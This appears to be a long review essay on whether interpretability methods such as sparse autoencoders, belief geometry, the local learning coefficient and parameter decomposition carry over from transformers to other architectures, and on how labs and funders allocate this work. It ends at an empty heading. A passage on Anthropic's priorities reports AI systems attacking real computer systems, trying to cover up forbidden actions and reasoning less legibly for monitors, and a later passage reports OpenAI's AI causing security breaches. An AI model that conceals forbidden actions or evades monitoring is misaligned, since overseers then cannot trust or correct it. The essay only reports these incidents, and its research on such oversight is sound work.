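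Many interpretability experiments measure the next token a model predicts, such as whether it begins its reply to a harmful request with "yes" or "no". Barez and colleagues note that a diffusion model works on several positions at a time, and conclude that many techniques and insights don't directly apply to it. Suppose a diffusion model writes a 30-token reply and settles one token in each round. It makes 30 predictions in the first round, 29 in the second and so on, for a total of 465, and its prediction for a position can change between rounds. The researcher has to decide which of these predictions to measure.

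In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary transformers of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. They didn't have to redesign the autoencoder, but they did have to choose which positions to train it on. A partly filled draft contains both masked and visible positions, so they trained separate autoencoders on each kind. For steering, they added a feature's direction to the residual stream in every round, at all positions or only at the masked ones.

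The researchers scored steering by how strongly the intended concept appeared in the text and how fluent the text remained. In the deepest layer they tested, Dream's best score was 0.38 and Qwen's was −0.02, although Qwen did slightly better in one of the middle layers. They conclude that steering often works better in diffusion models. But they added the steering direction in each of Dream's 30 rounds, which gave them more chances to influence the text, so the scores don't establish that Dream's features are better targets for steering.

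Researchers usually test an autoencoder by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. In Dream's early layers, some reconstructions improved the predictions. A perfect copy would leave them unchanged, so a low or negative loss on this test may not mean the reconstruction is accurate in a diffusion model.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues also tracked how the features at one position change from round to round. In a left-to-right transformer they don't change, because later tokens can't affect an earlier position. Dream solved 8 per cent of a set of maths word problems when it filled in positions in random order, but 56 to 59 per cent when it started with the positions it was most confident about. With these better orders, the features at masked positions shifted early and then settled. Features in the deep layers,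 however, kept changing even after the model had chosen the token, so the features a researcher finds at a position can depend on which round they examine.

Features and steering reveal little about whether the circuits are the same. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studies this directly, which is possible because developers often make a diffusion model by training an ordinary one further. It compares Dream and DiffuLLaMA with the models they were made from, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B respectively. The models in each pair have the same basic layers, but the diffusion model learned a new training task and its attention covers both earlier and later tokens.

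They used a version of edge attribution patching, the gradient method that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted to Mamba. For the diffusion models, the original and altered prompts differed only in their visible words and had the same positions masked, and they combined the measurements over the rounds. For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects. The table gives the Jaccard similarity between the two models' connections and the average layer of the important components before and after the conversion to diffusion.

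| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Average layer | Overlap, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives something | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Giving a year later than one in the prompt | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target (Countdown) | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

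A model can solve the first two tasks from the preceding text, while the other two depend on the whole sequence. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves much of the old computation on the first kind of task and reorganises it on the second. The average layers support this fairly well, but the overlap scores support it less well, because Qwen and Dream share more connections on the missing phrase than on the names, and the other pair shares few on any task.

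Even a small overlap can matter. Removing the connections that both models use for the names task cut accuracy to 28.1 per cent, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared connections left it at 92.4 per cent. But Dream inherited its connections from Qwen, so the overlap is not evidence that separately trained models converge. Someone studying a diffusion model trained from scratch, such as LLaDA, may not find the same circuit. The study also covers only examples that both models in a pair got right, which for Countdown was about a fifth of the total.

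The survey's judgement about techniques therefore seems slightly too pessimistic. Researchers could not measure "the next token" as before, but in both studies a few decisions about positions and rounds solved the problem. The survey's doubts about findings are better supported. On Countdown, someone who relied on knowing which layers mattered in Qwen would have looked at layers that were too late in Dream. Since these models keep the transformer's layers, findings can fail to carry over even when developers change only how a model is trained and generates text.

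### Sparse autoencoders on a genome model

Evo 2 differs from a language transformer in both its layers and its data. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) trained it to predict the next letter of DNA, using 9.3 trillion letters for the larger of two versions. The model combines attention with three kinds of convolution along the sequence. Unlike the convolutions in InceptionV1, these depend on the input.

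Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, did the interpretability work. Liv Gorton, who had earlier applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, is the first author of Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025), which describes how the team applied techniques it had developed on language models. The main autoencoder takes its input from layer 26 of the 32 in the smaller version of Evo 2. It turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features, according to *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), which reuses the autoencoder.

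Goodfire changed little in the autoencoder to handle Evo 2's convolutions. The team began with the standard ReLU version, then switched to one that keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of positions. The second version had a lower training loss, and its features looked equally clear. The team also tried several layers, including attention layers, and chose layer 26, which is convolutional, because its features looked most interesting to biologists. Layer 26 is later in the network than the layers the team had used in language models. Goodfire suggests that Evo 2 may need fewer layers to choose its next token because it has only four main tokens, A, C, G and T.

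The unfamiliar data required a bigger change. To label a feature in a language model, researchers usually show another model the passages that activate it most and ask what they have in common. This doesn't work directly on DNA, because neither people nor language models can recognise a gene by looking at a string of letters. The team therefore started from concepts that biologists had already marked on genomes. For a concept such as "protein-coding region", they compared the average feature strengths inside and outside the marked regions:

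$$d_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[f_i \mid \text{no concept}]$$

The features with the largest $d_i$ are the candidates. The subtraction removes features that are strong everywhere in the sample, such as one that responds to bacterial DNA in general. The calculation resembles the one for a steering vector.

The method found features for genes, the regions between them and several kinds of RNA. In the human genome, separate features marked coding regions, introns (non-coding stretches that the cell cuts out) and the first and last letters of exons (the parts of a gene that remain). Other features responded to DNA that codes for the coils and sheets in folded proteins. One feature from an autoencoder trained only on eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) responded to mutations that shift the reading of a gene or stop that reading too early.

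The researchers could check these matches against decades of biological research. They scored many features with F1, which is high only if a feature is active in most places where the concept occurs and in few others. Brixi and colleagues also used the exon and intron features to annotate the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. They successfully identified the structure of its genes this way, though mammoths share much of that structure with living mammals.

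The researchers tested one feature in more detail. It responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome, and to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as part of their immune defences. It kept responding when the researchers scrambled those short pieces, so Evo 2 must have used the surrounding DNA to some extent rather than simply memorising the viral sequences.

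Later tests of the same feature were less favourable. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, reports that the feature marks prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it is noisy or responds to other regions. After some processing, the feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while an ordinary classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* tested the autoencoders more broadly and got better results. Their features matched human genome annotations better than Evo 2's raw activations did in 42 of 55 evaluations, and 26 features had F1 scores above 0.7.

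Even if a feature matches an annotation, the model may not use it. *Hidden State Genomics*, a study of another genome model, found that labels based on correlation were inconsistent from layer to layer and not enough to support causal claims. Steering would test this more directly, but Goodfire reports only early signs of success and describes steering a genome model as considerably more complex than steering a language model.

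A sparse autoencoder needs only vectors, so it is unsurprising that researchers could train one on a convolutional layer. The more informative result is that its features matched real biology, which supports the idea that networks represent features as directions, even in a model with different layers and no human language in its training data. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites research in which automated interpretability scores did not distinguish trained transformers from random ones. An autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of Evo 2 would be a useful control, especially for features that match short DNA patterns, since even random convolutions respond to some patterns more than others. Features for exon boundaries or protein folds are less likely to appear by chance.

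The results also don't show how Evo 2 computes any of these features. To explain how it finds the end of an exon, researchers would have to trace the computation through the convolutions, and the autoencoder's generality doesn't make that easier. They couldn't read the circuit from the weights alone, as researchers did for curve detectors, because Evo 2's convolutions change with the input. Barez and colleagues think that the local reach of convolutions may produce more modular circuits than those in transformers, but they note that there are few large studies of modern convolutional networks.

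## Research programmes meant to apply to any network

Sparse autoencoders carried over to Evo 2, but tracing its circuits would still take detailed knowledge of its layers. Some researchers have tried to avoid this dependence by starting with mathematics that holds for any trained network, or for anything that predicts well. They hope the resulting methods will still work when the architecture changes. If they succeed, researchers will have less need to assume that the transformer will remain dominant.

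### The beliefs of a good predictor

Computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, starts from the data. Suppose a machine produces a text by moving between internal states and emitting a token at each step. An observer who knows the machine's rules but can't see its state predicts best by keeping a probability for each state and updating it after every token. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

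Take an invented machine with two states. In state A it emits a 0 with probability 0.8, in state B with probability 0.2, and otherwise it emits a 1. After each token it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.5 for state A raises it to 0.74 after seeing a 0, and to 0.84 after seeing another. In general, the update is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\,\mathbf{1}}$$

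where $\eta$ is the row of probabilities, $T^{(x)}$ contains the chances of emitting token $x$ while moving from one state to another, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, which makes the new probabilities sum to one.

When a process has three hidden states, a belief about which state it is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Different texts lead to different points, and for a test process called Mess3 the points form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes these patterns inside transformers trained only to predict the next token.

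In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs, on Mess3 and two harder processes. For each network they fitted one linear map, plus a constant, from the activations of all layers to the true beliefs. The angles between pairs of beliefs in the network matched the true angles with an R² between 0.99 and 1.00 for both transformers and LSTMs. The same procedure gave poor fits on untrained networks, so the pattern comes from training.

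No machine with a finite number of ordinary hidden states can generate the two harder processes. They can be described compactly with the mathematics of quantum theory or a generalisation of it, although the networks ran on ordinary hardware. The networks' activations matched these compact descriptions much better than an ordinary approximation based on the last three tokens, for which R² was at most 0.56.

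Belief geometry appears in both recurrent networks and transformers, at least on small synthetic tasks. Among the general programmes, this is the clearest case of a prediction that came true on several architectures.

The Mess3 result is weaker than it looks, however. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that in this process a linear map converts beliefs into next-token probabilities and back. A linear probe therefore can't distinguish a network that tracks the hidden states from one that tracks only its next prediction. The paper also finds belief geometry in ordinary language models as they read sequences from hidden processes, and uses probes for the next prediction as a control. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) adds another control, shuffling the belief labels before fitting the probe to check that it can't fit just any target.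 These controls make the probes more trustworthy, but only an intervention could establish that a network uses the beliefs.

Not every architecture learns to track beliefs. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained four kinds of network on tasks with exactly computable answers. In one task, a network had to learn a secret one-to-one matching and rule out options already used. In another, it had to track a machine that had five hidden states and new rules for every sequence. The errors in the table measure how far the uncertainty in a network's predictions was from the correct value.

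| Architecture | Ruling out options, error in bits | Tracking hidden states, error in bits | Recalling pairs, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5 |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Activations in Mamba's final layer formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. Mamba's lead over the transformer on this task is doubtful, because Agarwal and colleagues also report an error of only 0.000075 bits for another transformer of nearly the same size. The LSTM's failure is more striking, since the LSTMs that Riechers and colleagues trained represented beliefs almost perfectly. The tasks probably explain the difference. Those LSTMs each learned a single process and could store its rules in their weights, whereas this one had to read new rules at the start of each sequence and apply them.

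Researchers can use computational mechanics to work out what a network will represent if it predicts well, but not which architectures will predict well or which layers will carry out the update.

### How tightly the data fix the weights

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, concerns the many settings of a network's weights that give the same behaviour. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which roughly measures how many directions in the space of weights the data constrain. A low value means that the network's weights could change in many ways without worsening its performance much, so its solution is simple.

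Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by volume. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss (the error that training reduces) is within $\epsilon$ of the trained network's. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume typically follows

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. If a network has two weights and the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, then $\lambda = 1$, so a tolerance 16 times stricter leaves a sixteenth of the area. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$, then $\lambda = 1/4$ and half the area remains. Both networks have two weights, but the second solution needs much less precision.

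Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights at random, keep them close to the trained values $w^*$, and record how much the loss $L$ rises on average over $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\right)$$

The formula for the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how simple a network's solution is, doesn't refer to attention or convolution. Researchers have applied it to a convolutional image classifier, transformer language models, and purely linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which theory gives the correct value. In the image classifier, a higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the LLC and raised accuracy on new images, even though most versions had almost no training error left. The LLC thus picked up a difference that wasn't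 visible in the training error. But it is a single number for simplicity and doesn't explain what the network computes.

Developmental interpretability repeats such measurements during training and for separate parts of a network. A change in the results may mark when a new mechanism forms. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses a related measure, susceptibility, which records how a part of the model responds to a small change in the mix of training data. The paper tracks the induction circuit's development and reveals a structure that seems to count spaces. *Patterning* (2026) reverses the procedure by changing the training data to make the induction circuit form earlier or later. This kind of control could be useful even without a diagram of the circuit.

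### A test against a known circuit

Ideally, the parts that the mathematics picks out would be the ones that do the computation. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested this on Pythia-1B, a transformer that has partly learned to close nested brackets. They used interventions to identify a five-stage circuit for the task, then measured how tightly the data constrained each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs at all 154 saved points in training.

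Components that became more important for the brackets also tended to become more tightly constrained. The median correlation between the two changes was 0.51, but much of this was a trend shared by the whole model. The correlation also relied on a standard measure, the total curvature of the loss, which researchers can calculate without singular learning theory. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more informative about individual components. It tracked changes in importance across all the components together, but not the growth of circuit components that had already formed.

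Ji and colleagues also found that the usual way of estimating the LLC at this scale moves each weight by several times its own size and alters the model's predictions. This casts some doubt on earlier estimates for large language models, because the estimates are supposed to describe the region close to the trained weights.

To check the geometry, Ji and colleagues needed an independent account of the circuit. Causal abstraction, another general programme, provides a standard for judging such accounts. A researcher writes down an algorithm the network might be using, with variables such as the number of open brackets, and matches each variable to something inside the network. The algorithm is a good account if changing a variable in it always gives the same output as making the matching change in the network.

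This standard applies to any architecture, and researchers have met a modest version of it outside transformers. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced one stored name with another in Mamba, the model's output changed as expected from an algorithm that stores names there. But researchers still have to do the hard work of thinking of the algorithm and finding its variables.

### Splitting the weights into parts

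Parameter decomposition tries to find the parts of a computation without assuming that they are neurons, heads or layers. A small matrix shows the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (1, 0), only the first part of the weights affects the output, so a researcher could delete the second part without changing the result. On the input (0, 1), only the second part matters. In a trained network the right division isn't visible, so an algorithm has to search for it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three requirements: the parts must add up to the original weights, each input should require as few parts as possible, and each part should be simple.

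These requirements leave a loophole when parts cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both has no effect, so both seem unnecessary, although deleting either alone would change the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) therefore requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of supposedly unneeded parts is wholly or partly removed. During training, an adversary searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

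They applied this method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. The method split the model's 24 matrices into about 10,000 active parts, of which the model used an average of 205 at each position in a text. The method did not use more parts when it was given more, whereas sparse dictionaries tend to split their features as they grow. Two parts, one in a query matrix and one in a key matrix, captured the general tendency to attend to the previous token. The researchers also edited some parts by hand and changed the model's predictions of emoticons as they intended.

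The reconstruction was far from exact. When Braun and colleagues kept only the parts that their method marked as having any importance, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Robustness to the adversary was also limited. The KL divergence, a measure of how far the predictions moved from the original ones, was 0.83 after 20 adversarial steps and 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but it is unclear how robust a faithful decomposition should be.

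In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers describe the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. A commenter worried that the method depends on each part being needed only rarely, while a circuit for deception might be active much of the time. The researchers replied by pointing to the previous-token parts, which the model uses on almost every token, but conceded that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all of them were active everywhere.

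Braun and colleagues also write that parameter decomposition can "readily be applied to any architecture". Few experiments have tested this. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* uses it on Mamba, but mainly to choose a layer to steer. The best direct comparison is *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025), which uses a related method to divide one attention block of a small language model and one convolutional block of an image classifier into 100 parts each.

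The method can run on both attention and convolutional layers, but in these tests a lower reconstruction error did not bring a better explanation. The error was 40 per cent for the attention block and 23 per cent for the convolutional one, yet the attention block's parts were easier to interpret. Many of them responded to particular phrases or points of grammar. Some parts of the convolutional block responded to animal faces or colours, but many had no obvious meaning. The researchers used little computation and hardly any tuning.

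Braun and colleagues used a general method to find the parts of a transformer, but they needed detailed knowledge of attention to explain how parts of the attention layers work together. They used the query-key analysis that Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2021, pairing each query part with each key part and correcting for the way their model represents distance between tokens. Someone would have to work out a different analysis for a Mamba layer, probably one based on its step sizes and state.

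### What a general method can miss

A method that works on every network can miss why one architecture does better than another at a task. For example, transformers and LSTMs can form the same belief geometry, so that geometry can't explain why the transformer recalled pairs perfectly and the LSTM could not. Researchers learned why transformers are good at this by tracing the attention heads that match queries to keys.

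These methods may also apply less widely than their definitions imply. Much of the work used small transformers, and choices that suit them may work badly for other networks. Some recent extensions change the data or the kind of training but keep the architecture. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) studied a model of which sites in a grid are filled, where every grid had to contain a connected path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn this rule faster from sparsely filled grids, and retraining confirmed it. This was a useful prediction about a new subject, but the network was a 15-million-parameter transformer. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues for using the same tools in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from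 rewards.

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition, argues that mechanistic interpretability's current concepts are inadequate even for transformers, the architecture where they were developed. Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature. A small dictionary misses some features, and a large one breaks them into pieces. It is also unclear what it means for a representation to span several heads or layers. If Sharkey is right, more years of studying transformers with these concepts may not produce much that is worth carrying over to other architectures.

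Sharkey proposes treating mechanisms (parts of the weights that do a job) as more basic than features. A feature would then be whatever property of the input triggers a particular mechanism. Adam Shai, who worked on the belief-geometry experiments, agreed that the field probably lacks the right framework but doubted that the proposal was a large change. Shai rewrote Sharkey's argument with "activation" in place of "parameter" and found it read much the same. Sharkey answered that parameter decomposition keeps most of the older ideas, and that the post had not called it a new paradigm.

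Shai also mentioned a 2013 method for analysing recurrent networks. It probably can't work on standard convolutional networks, and it is hard to apply even to many recurrent systems in use today. But a method can be valuable without being general, since earlier researchers had used this one to produce detailed explanations.

Sharkey's criticism of the current concepts is persuasive, and the unstable dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose found support it. But it is an argument for better concepts, which could come from close study of one architecture as easily as from general theory. Researchers discovered most of the problems on Sharkey's list by using sparse autoencoders extensively on transformers, and parameter decomposition is partly a response to those findings.

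These programmes have so far been more useful for measuring networks than for explaining them. Researchers can calculate a local learning coefficient for a convolutional network, or find belief geometry in an LSTM, without a long study of either architecture. They have not yet used these programmes to explain an unfamiliar architecture as fully as Elhage and colleagues explained small attention-only transformers. Parameter decomposition comes closest to doing so, but there is little evidence for it outside transformers.

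A good test of weight decomposition would be to apply it to Mamba-130M and see whether it reveals the short convolution's known role in induction.

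## How laboratories and funders have divided their interpretability work

Researchers have tested even the general methods mostly on transformers, partly because of what laboratories and funders support. None of the funders discussed here publishes a split of its interpretability spending by architecture. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, sorts its grants by research topic. Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute describe their programmes and give examples of projects. Readers therefore have to infer the division from the calls for proposals, the grant recipients and the networks those recipients study.

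A grant's title can be a poor guide to which architectures the money supports. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists David Bau of Northeastern University among the recipients of a $14,459,002 round. Northeastern later received another $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting large language models. Someone sorting grants by title would probably count that money as spending on transformers, although Bau also co-wrote the 2024 study that edited facts in Mamba, a different architecture. The grant pages don't link payments to papers, so they don't show who paid for the Mamba work.

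### Google DeepMind and Anthropic turn to nearer problems

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of negative results on downstream tasks, the practical jobs for which people had hoped to use the autoencoders' features. The announcement, whose title gives this reason, appears in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

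*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, describes the team's broader shift over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now tries to solve problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well, picks those where it has a comparative advantage, and judges progress by experiment.

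The team made this change because it wanted its work to be more useful, not because of architecture, but the change still affects how much of the work would carry over to a new design. Arb Research describes the typical tools of pragmatic interpretability as light ones, such as steering and probing. Paulo and colleagues got both to work on Mamba with hardly any changes. The team has therefore moved, apparently unintentionally, towards tools that transfer more easily to other architectures. However, these tools reveal little about how a model computes its answers.

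Anthropic kept to the more ambitious aim for longer. Its *Circuit Tracing* (2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, sparse networks that learn to imitate the outputs of a model's MLPs using features from a large dictionary. Researchers can then graph how those features affect one another on a given prompt. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) credit this method with finding circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models. But they note that it doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the links between features are noisy unless researchers calculate them separately for each prompt.

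Circuit tracing also takes a lot of compute. Barez and colleagues estimate that training cross-layer transcoders on a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours. Much of that effort is specific to models with MLPs, so researchers who moved to Mamba would first have to choose another part of the network for the transcoders to imitate, as researchers did for fact editing.

Anthropic has since changed direction too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun research that describes what models are doing at different levels of abstraction.

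One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers may soon be less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is the recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and the team has put a lot of work into helping them.

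Over 18 months, the team has little reason to worry about a change of architecture. The Lindy formula gives about a 14 per cent chance of one in that time. In the earlier toy calculation, depth is the better choice at that probability even if no findings carry over to the new architecture. But the case for depth relies on reaching a full explanation, and 18 months leaves little time for that.

### OpenAI changes the model to make it readable

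In OpenAI's best-known recent work in this area, from November 2025, Gao and colleagues instead train transformers to be easier to understand from the start. They do this because they think existing methods produce readable circuits by hiding complicated calculations inside the units of the explanation, so a circuit may partly reflect the researchers' choice of units.

They used a design much like GPT-2 and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries in every weight matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

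Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code, then gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while it still performed well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

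In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, so a person can follow every step.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result is above a threshold. This is an unreliable way to count brackets because the average also depends on the number of tokens. One open bracket among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, and so do two among 20, although the first list needs one closing bracket and the second needs two. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long nested list would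 cause the model to make a mistake. Such lists also caused mistakes in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

Knowledge carried over in this case, because researchers used a circuit in one network to predict a mistake in others whose internals nobody had analyzed. But all the networks were transformers, and the shared mistake doesn't prove that the ordinary ones use the same circuit.

Gao and colleagues also looked for a more direct link by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an ordinary transformer and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

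A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability, which is far too much for the method to be applied to leading models. Gao and colleagues propose two alternatives. One is to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and use them to learn what to look for in larger systems. The other is to train a bridged model only on a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception.

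The first plan depends on transformers learning "universal circuit motifs" that recur in sparse and dense models of every size. This is the universality hypothesis restricted to one architecture. Gao and colleagues call it plausible, but they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

By 2026, OpenAI's leaders had a more urgent use for interpretability. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, staff spent part of the summer trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Over the same period, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, which trained the sparse autoencoders on Evo 2.

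The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had studied curve detectors at OpenAI and later joined Goodfire. A company with security problems took an interest in Cammarata's work, which fits the idea that research skill stays useful after an architecture is replaced. But this is again only one career, and the interest may have had nothing to do with the work on InceptionV1.

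### From deep learning in general to language models

In its 2021 call, which led to the round that included Bau, Open Philanthropy asked for projects that work with deep learning systems, which include convolutional and recurrent networks as well as transformers. The list of recipients gives names and universities, but not individual sums or architectures. It also includes people working on human feedback and on measuring risks, so the $14.5 million was not all for interpretability.

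Open Philanthropy later recommended $100,000 to FAR AI, a research organisation, for a project led by Alex Tamkin to develop a more interpretable alternative to the transformer. This hedge differs from studying Mamba, which prepares researchers for a design that engineers are already adopting for its efficiency. Tamkin's project was meant to offer engineers a more interpretable design. Its value depends heavily on whether anyone would use the result, or whether researchers learn something about ordinary transformers from it.

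Open Philanthropy recommended a larger grant, $737,000 over two years, to the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group. Its leader, Atticus Geiger, is one of the main researchers in causal abstraction, a general method. The grant description doesn't specify an architecture. Besides research, the grant funds open course materials and a mentorship programme. If skills carry over between architectures better than findings do, this training should remain useful when architectures change, even if the students practise only on transformers.

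### The 2025 call

The biggest call was Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, starred the 8 it most wanted to fund, and warned that it would hold 3 others to a high bar. It also admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew well.

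Nine of the areas fall under model transparency or "trust from first principles", the two groups closest to interpretability. The table sorts them by architecture, using the descriptions in Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), which does not sort them this way itself. "General" means that the methods requested would work on networks of many designs, and "bound" means that a project would mostly concern one design. "Neither" covers areas that leave this open or don't involve analysing a network's layers.

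| Research area | Priority | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Starred | Neither | Sets practical goals and accepts any method that uses a model's internals |
| Activation monitoring | Ordinary | General | Probes need only activations |
| Finding feature representations | Ordinary | General | The methods start from activations or weights of any kind |
| Toy models for interpretability | Ordinary | Neither | Some toy models have attention and others don't |
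| Externalizing reasoning | Ordinary | Neither | Trains small models to write out their reasoning |
| Interpretability benchmarks | Ordinary | Neither | Depends on which networks the benchmark includes |
| More transparent architectures | High bar | Bound | Each project builds and tests a new design |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Starred | General | Uses statistics of activations to estimate rare outputs |
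| Theoretical study of inductive biases | Ordinary | General | Concerns what training favours in neural networks |

Some of these judgements are debatable. Toy models could count as architecture-bound, for instance, because the guide states a preference for ones that help explain language models and suggests attention-only networks as an example. But moving one or two rows would still leave the call slightly in favour of general methods. None of the nine areas requires applicants to test a method on a second architecture, so a team could win a grant for a general method and spend all of it on one transformer.

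In its guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy notes weak evidence that language models have features that are not simple directions, and strong evidence that other architectures do. Researchers could study this difference between architectures directly, but Open Philanthropy instead asks applicants to search for such features in large language models. This fits the aims of the call for proposals, since the first of its two motivations is to make language model agents safe as they approach human ability.

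Open Philanthropy sets a high bar for work on new architectures, which looks like a retreat from the kind of project Tamkin led. It still calls the topic promising in the abstract, but says the idea has had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and worries that it may lack the expertise to identify useful proposals. It also asks applicants to end up with a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70M, because success in a toy network may mean little.

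According to the guide, a design close to today's leading models is more likely to give insights that transfer to them, but a very different design might be much easier to understand. OpenAI tried the first option with its weight-sparse models, which keep the transformer's layers and change only how many weights it may use.

### Other funders

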